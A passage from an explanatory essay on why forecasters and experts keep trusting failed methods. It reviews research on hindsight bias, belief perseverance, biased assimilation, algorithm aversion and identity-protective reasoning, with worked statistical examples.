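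Even a true defence may excuse less than the forecaster wants. Suppose the coup had a one-in-three chance of succeeding and bringing in a harsher regime. That would support a forecaster who had put the probability of such a regime at about a third, but it would do much less to excuse one who had said 80%.

Nobody knows how close the coup came to succeeding. When *Critical Review*, a political science journal, held a symposium on Tetlock's book in 2010, one contributor proposed using computers to simulate large numbers of alternative histories. Tetlock had considered the idea promising in theory but impractical. Simulations might at least force experts to say what they think would have had to be different for the coup to succeed. But the results would depend on the programmer's assumptions, and two experts who disagree about the real coup will probably disagree about those assumptions too.

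Other critics thought the test had been unfair to experts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), called Tetlock's questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The chimp is an imaginary guesser that gives three possible answers equal probability, and the experts barely beat it. Caplan pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately left out "dumb questions", on which experts would have done well and the chimp badly. The fixed answers also helped the chimp by ruling out absurd predictions, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. In the symposium, another contributor developed this point and added that experts agree on much reliable information, which politicians overlook in favour of the most extreme opinions.

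This is a fair defence of expertise, because a poor score on Tetlock's questions doesn't show that an economist knows nothing about tariffs, but it is a weaker defence of the forecasts. Simple rules that projected recent trends forward were more accurate than the experts on the same questions. An expert who answers a question with 80% confidence also implies that it isn't too hard to forecast.

In his symposium paper *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) agreed that experts forecast badly but argued that Tetlock had measured the "idiosyncratic, generally opaque" ways in which individuals reach their opinions and had not compared alternative methods. Experts know many facts, he said, but their training gives them no reliable way of turning facts into predictions. During the Cold War, for example, liberals and conservatives looked at the same stockpiles of weapons, but liberals predicted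 that only arms-control treaties could prevent disaster, while conservatives predicted that strong deterrence would.

If that is right, it helps explain why the excuses were so hard to refute. Unlike the port planner, an expert who made a forecast by weighing impressions of the Kremlin has no calculation to repeat. Such an expert can sincerely believe that the same way of judging would have given the right answer if one fact had been different.

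Bueno de Mesquita proposed judging a method by whether it beats the alternatives, whether it works on outcomes still unknown when the prediction was made, and whether others can learn to use it. He believes his own models pass. They use game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on what others choose, and he reports that he and others have published hundreds of the models' predictions in books and peer-reviewed journals.

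Bueno de Mesquita also had to explain away an awkward result that Tetlock had cited from a *Financial Times* competition. Readers chose a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. The answer should be zero if everyone reasons perfectly and expects everyone else to do so, but it was about 18. He replied that the readers were playing a different game, because many of them would tie on the obvious answer and share a small chance of the prize, so it was worth guessing something else. His defence was that the theory's conditions were not met. This may well be true, but he offered it after the result, and nothing he reports about the competition tests it.

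His account of his forecasting record is more persuasive because it includes a defeat. In 1994 his model predicted European Union decisions better than its rivals, but other models did better in a larger and more demanding comparison in 2006. He then built a new version and reported that it outperformed those rivals on the 2006 data. By his own second standard, this is weaker evidence than a fresh forecast, since the outcomes were already known when he tested it. But he did change the method after the defeat, which he could do because its predictions came from a written model that he and his competitors could run on the same cases.

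## Why experience with forecasts corrects methods slowly

Bueno de Mesquita could see that his model had fallen behind its rivals because researchers had tested them on the same cases. Few forecasters get a comparison like that. Many see only some of their results, or see them years late, so they can keep trusting a bad method without having to explain away its failures.

Regular feedback doesn't always help either. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. In one test, eight strangers had to use a long log to cross a six-foot wall. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge and who gave up, and felt that they were seeing each man's true nature. Every few months they learned how earlier candidates had done at the officer school, and their forecasts turned out to be little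 better than guesses. The news depressed them for a while, but they made forecasts about the next candidates as confidently as before.

Kahneman and his colleague did not dispute the statistics on their forecasts, but knowing their overall record did not change how a particular candidate looked to them. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity and compared it to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows about it.

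### Why weak evidence can feel strong

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argue that people feel confident in a prediction when the evidence fits together and points to one outcome, whether or not that evidence predicts well. In one experiment, they asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. The tests in one pair usually gave similar scores, while scores on the other two were unrelated. Participants knew all four tests were equally good predictors. They were more confident when using the similar pair, although the unrelated pair allows better predictions.

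Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with grades. If the tests are unrelated, their combined correlation with grades is 0.57. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the combined figure is only 0.42, because the second test mostly repeats the first. Similarly, a political analyst who reads five colleagues learns little more than from reading one if all five rely on the same source.

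Kahneman and Tversky also report more than 200 predictions by experienced officers on an Israeli selection board. The officers knew of research that had found a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 between their predictions and later results. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate who seems two standard deviations better than average should get a forecast only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Yet the officers predicted top grades as often as the school awarded them.

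A correlation of 0.3 is still useful to an army that has to choose its officers somehow. The army could reasonably have kept the assessments and made the predictions less extreme.

### Judges who see only the cases they select

An employer who rejects an applicant rarely learns how that person would have done. In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth built a formal model of how this kind of missing feedback keeps people confident in poor judgement. They summarise it in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981).

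Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and the employer hires 20 after interviews that don't predict performance. On average, 14 of the 20 would succeed without training. If good training helps two of the other six succeed, the employer sees 16 successes out of 20 and concludes that the interviews work. But the successes come from the high base rate and the training, and 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well without the training.

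In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. According to *Belief in the unstructured interview*, these students did not differ meaningfully from those accepted at first in grades, clinical performance, honours or the number who dropped out. This was only one school, but without the law its interviewers would never have seen how the applicants they rejected performed there.

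Forecasters can also cause the results they predict. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who gives better service to customers who look like generous tippers. If good service brings larger tips, the waiter's predictions will come true even if the waiter has no skill at spotting generous tippers. The waiter could test the predictions by serving some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but would lose tips if the predictions were right. So even someone who understands the problem may choose not to test their predictions.

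Acting on a forecast often makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. A bank that predicts default and refuses the loan never sees whether the borrower would have repaid it. A government that acts on a warning of famine may prevent the famine, and then nobody can easily tell whether the warning was right or a false alarm.

### Kind and wicked settings

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the situation in which people learn something with the one in which they use it. In a kind setting, the two situations match except for random noise, and feedback is plentiful and accurate. In a wicked setting, the two situations differ systematically, so people learn the wrong lesson from experience or learn nothing.

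One of their examples is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting typhoid, before other symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. He was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Seeing more patients would only have made him more confident. The port planner would face another kind of mismatch if the past growth had come from a rival port closing, because accurate traffic records would no longer be a good guide to future traffic.

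Kahneman suggests two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn its regularities. In his view, anaesthetists have a better chance of developing sound intuitions than radiologists do. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition. Kahneman analysed eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at one firm and found an average correlation of 0.01 between their rankings in different years. The advisers' yearly bonuses gave them feedback, but mostly about luck. The rankings give no sign that some advisers were better than others, though they can't rule out a skill that all of them shared equally.

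Hogarth and colleagues call a kind setting, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, necessary for accurate intuition, but it isn't sufficient. Brier's rain forecasters soon learned whether it had rained, yet when they gave rain a high probability, it rained far less often than they predicted. That error shows up only when someone collects the forecasts and counts how often it rained. Specialists who make five-year political forecasts have far fewer outcomes to count, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have almost none.

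### How many forecasts a review needs

Suppose a forecaster claims that 80% of their yes-or-no forecasts come true, when the real rate is 65%. A reviewer wants no more than about a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the real rate is 65%. The number of independent forecasts needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

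The square roots measure how much luck affects a single result at each hit rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The reviewer would reject the claim if 35 or fewer of 50 forecasts came true. This would happen about 6% of the time to a forecaster with a true rate of 80%, and about 81% of the time to one with a true rate of 65%. A specialist who makes five forecasts a year would need ten years to provide this evidence.

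The forecasts also have to be independent and, like the fifty states in a single election, they often aren't. If any two results have a correlation of r, then n forecasts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 50 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or about five. Making more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because at that correlation the figure never rises above five. Even a correlation of 0.02 is enough to stop any number of forecasts from matching 50 independent ones.

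Five independent forecasts are far too few to distinguish a true hit rate of 65% from a claimed 80%. A forecaster with the lower rate will get at least four of the five right 43% of the time, which would appear to support the claim. Such a forecaster could work in good faith for a decade without seeing clear evidence of a problem.

### How hindsight removes the surprise

The reviewer in this calculation has a written record. Forecasters who rely on memory may not notice their misses because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how much they had expected it.

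In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read one of four possible endings, presented as the true one. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. In one group, students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, and those who read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and reading an ending made it seem likelier in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

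The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won also rated this detail as much more important than did those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff accepts that a result can teach people something about its causes, which might justify part of the increase. But people should then be able to tell they have learned something, and mostly they can't. When he asked another group to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. According to *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016), people who had thought Nixon unlikely to meet Mao later remembered thinking it likely.

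Forecasters have little reason to review their method when an outcome no longer seems surprising. Moderate forgetting is enough to have this effect. A forecaster who is right 65% of the time but remembers three of every seven misses as hits will sincerely report a hit rate of 80%.

The strength of the bias remains uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, but the other two failed, including a preregistered attempt by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Chen's team also reproduced a related experiment from 1977, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

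Writing predictions down may not make outcomes feel more surprising either. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their results seemed. The answers were unrelated to whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Registration may have failed to prevent hindsight bias, or there may have been little to prevent. In either case, a written forecast is useful because other people can check it, whatever its author remembers.

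Hindsight bias can accompany real learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier research in which people who had learned the true values of some items misremembered their estimates but also made better estimates of new items. A forecaster may similarly learn a lot about a country while forgetting how badly the old method performed.

### A harsher standard for formulas

People can abandon a method quickly when it is a formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts who weigh the evidence in their heads (clinical prediction) with fixed rules that combine it (statistical prediction). The studies covered outcomes such as success in training or reoffending after prison, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later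 combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found rules about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often did equally well but were substantially better in only a few studies.

The rules can be very simple. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) used a linear formula to predict how professors would rate 111 graduate students. Such a formula multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Einhorn and Hogarth cite the paper as evidence that even formulas that weight every factor equally predict better than clinical judgement.

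In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied why people still prefer the expert. Participants saw forecasts by a statistical model, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Participants lost more confidence in the model than in the human when the two made similar mistakes.

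There are good reasons to treat an expert's mistakes differently from a formula's. A person may learn from a mistake that a fixed formula would repeat, and may know something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Such cases are rare, though, and an expert who overrides the formula every week because of them will soon lose its benefit. These reasons also don't explain why participants preferred a human they had just watched do worse than the formula. An expert who says that one miss proves little about their own judgement should apply the same standard to a formula.

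Later experiments found that the aversion has limits. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, which reduced their accuracy.

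## Why a belief outlasts the evidence for it

Even a forecaster who gets prompt feedback and remembers it accurately may keep trusting a bad method. People often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Tetlock had to calculate from experts' own probabilities how far they should have changed their minds. Experimenters can avoid this calculation by inventing all the evidence and then telling participants it was made up. Participants who had no other reason for the belief should then return to what they thought before.

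### Scores that meant nothing

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then told each student that she had done well or badly, a result they had assigned at random beforehand. When the researchers explained this, the students understood and accepted it. Yet those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

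In the second experiment, other students watched the whole session, including the explanation. They too kept their first impressions of the performer's ability. Vanity can't fully explain the effect, since the observers' own ability was not in question.

Ross and colleagues found that most performers gave up their mistaken views of themselves when the researchers also described how first impressions persist. Simply telling participants about a deception tends to be less effective. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that in most early research on the subject, it did not completely undo the deception's effects.

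Telling participants the truth sometimes works well, though. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 52% of participants came to believe in an event that had never happened. Only 6.8% still believed in it just after the researchers told them the truth, and three days later, 8% of those who replied still did. One likely reason for the difference from the suicide-note study is that learning an event was invented settles whether it happened, whereas people who learn their score was invented still don't know how good they are at judging suicide notes.

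### Firefighters who take risks

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied a belief closer to forecasting, about whether a test of risk-taking predicts success as a firefighter. Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had answered five questions from the test. The successful firefighter had made the risky choices in the version half the students read, and the cautious ones in the other version. The researchers then told most of the students that the cases were fictitious and that nobody running the experiment knew how risk-taking and success were really related.

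Afterwards the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. The table shows the difference between the two estimates, in percentage points, for the second experiment, which had six groups of ten students. A positive figure means the students expected risk-takers to do better.

| What the students did | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured cautious men | Gap |
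|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cases | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Read the cases, then learned they were invented | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |
| Read the cases, explained the pattern in writing, then learned they were invented | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |

About half of the gap remained, and about two-thirds among students who had written an explanation. It would have disappeared if the students had gone back to their original views. The extra effect of explaining could be chance on this measure alone, but it was statistically significant when the researchers combined the measure with two others.

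Most of the lasting change in belief may have been among students who read about successful cautious firefighters. In the first experiment, students who had read no cases already expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option about 25 points more often than unsuccessful ones. If the second group of students started with a similar view, those who read about successful risk-takers ended up fairly close to where they began.

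Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested 366 people on the same subject and measured their opinions beforehand. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that attitude to risk makes no difference, the average opinion was 4.26 at the start. It rose to 5.55 after people read an invented study favouring risk-takers and fell only to 5.10 when they learned that the study had never taken place, so about 65% of the change remained. They also classify 68.5% of the participants as showing the bias, because their scores stayed at least 0.2 points above the starting level. This figure is less reliable, since some people probably met that threshold just by answering a little inconsistently.

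### How the explanation survives

Anderson and colleagues propose that people keep a belief after losing the evidence for it because they have come up with an explanation for why it is true. A student who reads about a successful risk-taker looks for a reason and imagines a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands outside. A student who reads about the opposite case imagines a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless one rushes in and endangers everyone.

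Once the student has such an explanation, it supports the belief without the two cases, because it rests on what the student already thinks about fires. When the researchers then withdraw the cases, the student accepts that the two men never existed, but has heard nothing against the idea that bravery saves lives. The explanation still makes that idea seem likely, so the student keeps believing it.

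The students' written answers give this account some support. In the first experiment, some students gave a general reason why risk-takers or cautious people should do better, while others merely restated what the two cases showed. Those who gave a general reason kept their belief more strongly, as one would expect if the explanation is what lasts. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. In a later paper, *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, Anderson and New suggest that people's beliefs may depend on which causal arguments come to mind more readily.

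In interviews afterwards, the students described the correction accurately and none of them doubted it, but they thought it hardly mattered because they considered the relationship obviously real. Although the researchers had just convinced half the students that the relationship was negative, a student who had read about successful risk-takers warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

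Anderson and colleagues accept that a particular student could reasonably keep the belief. Even an invented case can draw attention to a real cause, or remind someone of good evidence they had overlooked. But each student read cases assigned at random, and the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs about the same job, so they can't both be right.

### A stricter standard for unwelcome results

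A belief that survives in this way also affects how people judge new evidence. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which design went with which result, so neither side had the better methods overall.

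The students rated how well each study had been conducted, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that backed their view an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the study that backed theirs an average of −0.3 and the other −2.1. According to the researchers, people tend to accept evidence that fits their views at face value and look hard for faults in the rest, a tendency they called biased assimilation.

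Lord and colleagues also reported that reading both studies left each side more extreme, but later research mostly doesn't support this. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people. The ratings were as lopsided as before, and both sides again said their views had hardened. But the original experiment had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different mixtures, both sides moved towards the evidence they had read. Among people who began with moderate views, each study changed belief about deterrence by roughly a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale.

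Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also observed substantial biased assimilation across four studies, and Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. A forecaster who calls a critic's study badly designed may therefore still have become a little less confident because of it. The size of the change matters more, and among Tetlock's hedgehogs it was far too small.

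Scientists judge research in a similar way. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler sent a description of an experiment on extrasensory perception to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. In this kind of experiment, a "receiver" tries to identify what a "sender" somewhere else is looking at. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the work, such as how well the experimenters had kept sender and receiver apart. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (ersby, 2013), a blog post that summarises the paper, reports that both groups rated experiments more highly when they agreed with the results. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

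Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. The written comments followed a different pattern from the ratings, with sceptics criticising the good experiments less than the bad ones and parapsychologists criticising both equally. So the sceptics could still recognise good work, even though their ratings depended partly on the result.

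### When extra suspicion is reasonable

A surprising result really is more likely to come from a faulty study. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a forecasting method works, and thinks that 70% of studies are sound. Sound studies reach the right answer nine times in ten, and flawed ones are no better than tossing a coin. Now a study reports that the method fails. A sound study would report this with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a flawed one with probability 0.5. The probability that the study is sound is therefore

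0.7 × 0.18 / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.46

If the study had reported that the method works, the same calculation would give 0.79. The reader therefore has good reason to trust one study more than the other, even if they look equally careful on paper. The difference is even larger for someone who is almost certain, as many sceptics are about extrasensory perception. Biased ratings alone don't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

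But the unwelcome study should still count as evidence, as a missed forecast should. On these figures, confidence in the method should fall from 90% to 72%.

Two people who see the same evidence can reasonably end up disagreeing more. Jern and colleagues (2014) describe two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. Both see that the patient has high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in their own diagnosis. They may both be reasoning correctly, but only if they also disagree about something else, such as which disease is more likely to raise cholesterol.

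Checking surprising results more carefully is also sensible, since time is limited, but it can distort a reader's view of the overall evidence. Suppose ten studies favour a method and ten don't, and four on each side are flawed. A reader who finds every flaw in the unfavourable studies but never checks the favourable ones will count ten studies for the method and six against. Each criticism is correct, but there are only six sound studies on each side.

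Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result against a researcher's own theory should carry the same weight as one in its favour. If researchers check unwelcome results more carefully, a result against the theory should usually carry more weight, because it has survived more checking. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who concedes that their method is faulty deserves more belief than one who reports that it is fine.

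### What happens to a method after a miss

People who use a forecasting method usually have an explanation of why it works. The port planner might say that traffic kept doubling because inland factories were expanding and each new shipping line attracted others. When the 2022 forecast fails, the planner corrects the date. But a shortfall of 270,000 containers doesn't obviously contradict this explanation, so the doubling rule still seems sensible and the planner uses it again. If the growth really came from a rival port that was closing, the explanation was false from the start, even though it fitted every figure in the table.

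The firefighter experiments are more like discovering that the evidence for a method was wrong than like seeing one of its forecasts fail. Suppose an analyst notices that consumer confidence fell in a survey before each of the last four recessions, and reasons that worried households put off buying cars. Later the analyst finds that a spreadsheet had matched each survey with the wrong year. The analyst should now trust the survey no more than before seeing the pattern, but the explanation about households is as plausible as ever. A single missed forecast justifies a much smaller loss of trust, because the earlier record is still intact.

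None of these experiments followed forecasters whose own method had failed, so applying them to forecasting methods is an inference. The firefighter studies come closest, because they concerned whether an attitude to risk predicts success, but the participants had only just learned of the idea and had no stake in it. Ross and colleagues tested people's confidence in their own judgement. Lord and colleagues, Koehler, and Masnick and Zimmerman tested opinions of methods, but only of other people's research methods. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people rated a study's methods more highly when its result matched what they had expected.

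The effect could be stronger or weaker in experts than in these participants. An economist who has used a model for twenty years has far more real evidence for it than the participants got from two invented firefighters, which justifies more confidence. The economist has probably also explained to students and clients many times why the model works, and explaining a belief seems to make it harder to give up.

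One test of an explanation is whether anything supports it apart from the record it was meant to explain. The climate modellers whose forecasts overshot could point to physics that other researchers had tested separately, for instance by measuring in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Only the traffic table supported the planner's story about factories. If asked, the port's new customers would have told the planner that they used to send their containers to the rival port.

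## How professional identity and careers protect a method

The students who read about firefighters had nothing to lose by changing their minds, but an economist who gives up a model may lose clients, colleagues and the benefit of years of training.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people reason differently when a belief affects their standing in a group they value. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out that one voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so a voter who gets the science wrong isn't harmed by the mistake. But if the voter's friends and colleagues all take one side, a voter who takes the other can lose trust, friendships and even work. The voter therefore tends to read the evidence to fit the group's view, which Kahan calls identity-protective cognition.

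This can be sensible for an individual, but it does harm when everyone does it, because the public then can't agree on facts that affect them all. Kahan thinks the conditions for it are rare, and Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth* (2021) calls them "pathological". Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

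### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Kahan's team gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Some participants read that it was about a new skin cream, and whether patients' rashes got better or worse. Others read that it was about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and whether crime rose or fell. The numbers were the same in both cases, and the researchers swapped the column headings so that either answer could be correct. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a later paper about the same kind of problem, gives this example:

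| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In the data Kahan's experiment showed participants, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. But crime rose in 223 cities with gun control, fell in 75 others with gun control, and rose in 107 without it. A reader who compares 223 with only one of the other two numbers will conclude that gun control made crime worse. Of the participants, 59% chose the wrong answer.

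Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. Among the top tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Numeracy helped people with the gun table mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it contradicted it, compared with a gap of 25 points among people with low numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who reason well use that skill selectively, to defend their group's position.

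If that were true of experts, training might make them better at defending a bad method. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, and most later studies have not found the same pattern. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that politics affected how people read the tables, but they did not find a larger effect among numerate people. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever side the numbers supported.

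Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team that reproduced Kahan's result, six that failed to and three with mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. So Stagnaro and colleagues registered their plans in advance and recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers agreed it was representative enough. They tested these people with data tables on five disputed topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

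Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. The gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. For gun control, Kahan's original topic, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. Kahan's theory predicts the opposite, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Loyalty or prior belief

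An answer that suits people's politics usually also matches what they already believe about the facts. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard experiments therefore often can't show what causes the bias.

Suppose 40 of 100 people work out the table correctly. The other 60 guess, and 35 of them pick the answer they already thought was true. Then 75 of the 100 will get it right when the table supports their beliefs, and 65 when it contradicts them. That ten-point gap is about as large as the one Stagnaro and colleagues found, even though nobody in the example cares what their friends think. These people might have got their beliefs from a newspaper or from studies they had read.

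Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by controlling for participants' prior beliefs about each topic. Prior beliefs had their own effect of about 6 points, but the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is fairly good evidence that prior belief doesn't fully explain the effect of political identity. It isn't conclusive, because survey questions measure beliefs crudely, and any part of a belief they miss can look like loyalty.

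People seem to read evidence somewhat more accurately when it suits their side, at least on some topics, and loyalty is a plausible reason. The claim that better reasoners are more biased has not held up. But more numerate people were not less biased either, which suggests that mathematical skill does not guarantee that a forecaster will avoid this bias.

### From party to profession

A method can matter to an expert much as a political opinion matters to a party member. An economist's doctorate may certify skill with one kind of model, and that model can also determine who reviews the economist's papers, which conferences are worth attending and what clients will pay for. Some methods define whole schools, including the rival schools of AI forecasting. A single forecast has none of these effects on a career. Everyone in the profession gets some forecasts wrong, so admitting an error does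 little harm and may even look honest. But if the economist conceded that the model doesn't work, that would cast doubt on years of the economist's own research and on the work of friends.

Suppose a better model would save an economist's clients $1 million a year. The economist would earn an extra $20,000 by adopting it but lose $50,000 from courses and consulting based on the old one. Switching would leave the economist $30,000 worse off, even though the clients would gain far more than that.

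The comparison with voters is imperfect because a forecaster's mistakes can have personal consequences. A trader who keeps using a bad model loses money, but an academic who occasionally comments on foreign politics may lose nothing by making a bad prediction. If Kahan's argument applies to professions, we should expect experts to defend their methods most when they lose little by being wrong and would lose a lot by changing methods.

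But a forecaster with no career to protect might also concede a failed forecast and keep the method, because a single miss is often weak evidence against a method. To find an effect of identity, researchers would have to compare people who trusted a method equally before the same miss but had different amounts to lose, and see whether those with more to lose changed their minds less.

Studies would also have to separate what experts believe from what they say. Kahan's theory is about belief, since it holds that a group's opinion affects how people read the evidence. A career can affect what experts say without changing what they believe. An economist might privately conclude that a model is broken but keep defending it to clients, and more evidence against the model would not change that.

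### What professionals believe in private

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public to interpret ambiguous laws. Both groups were divided along cultural lines over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana, but only the public's interpretations followed their values. Practising lawyers resembled the judges, while law students were only slightly less biased than the public. The researchers concluded that legal training and experience protect people from political bias when they do legal work.

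The judges answered a survey, with no case to decide and no voters watching, so the study comes closer to measuring private judgement than public conduct. Its results are encouraging about professional training. But it tested whether political loyalty interferes with using a professional method, so it doesn't show whether forecasters' loyalty to their method interferes with how they judge it. A judge who reads a law the way other judges do is also behaving as a loyal member of the profession. Nobody in the study had to consider evidence that the usual ways of interpreting laws give poor results.

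*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured how researchers respond to evidence from their own field. Psychologists first read summaries of published findings, usually three each, and stated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the results of large replications of the same studies and gave new probabilities. The analysis covered 1,096 people.

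McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an imaginary psychologist who had the same starting beliefs, trusted the replication and reasoned perfectly. This imaginary psychologist averages the first estimate of the effect with the new result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

| Effect the replication should have had | Average belief before | Average belief after | Calculated belief |
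|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence in the finding | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Raise confidence in the finding | 68% | 80% | 97% |

When the psychologists should have lost confidence, they lowered it by about 60% of the calculated amount. This is about the same as Tetlock's foxes and far more than his hedgehogs, though the two calculations aren't strictly comparable. Psychologists who doubted a replication had good reason to change their minds less, but even among those who gave it the best possible ratings, confidence fell only to 17% on average, rather than the calculated 4%.

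When the psychologists' confidence should have risen, it rose by only about 40% of the calculated amount. A wish to protect published findings would instead have made them quicker to accept good news than bad. They seem to have been cautious about new evidence in general.

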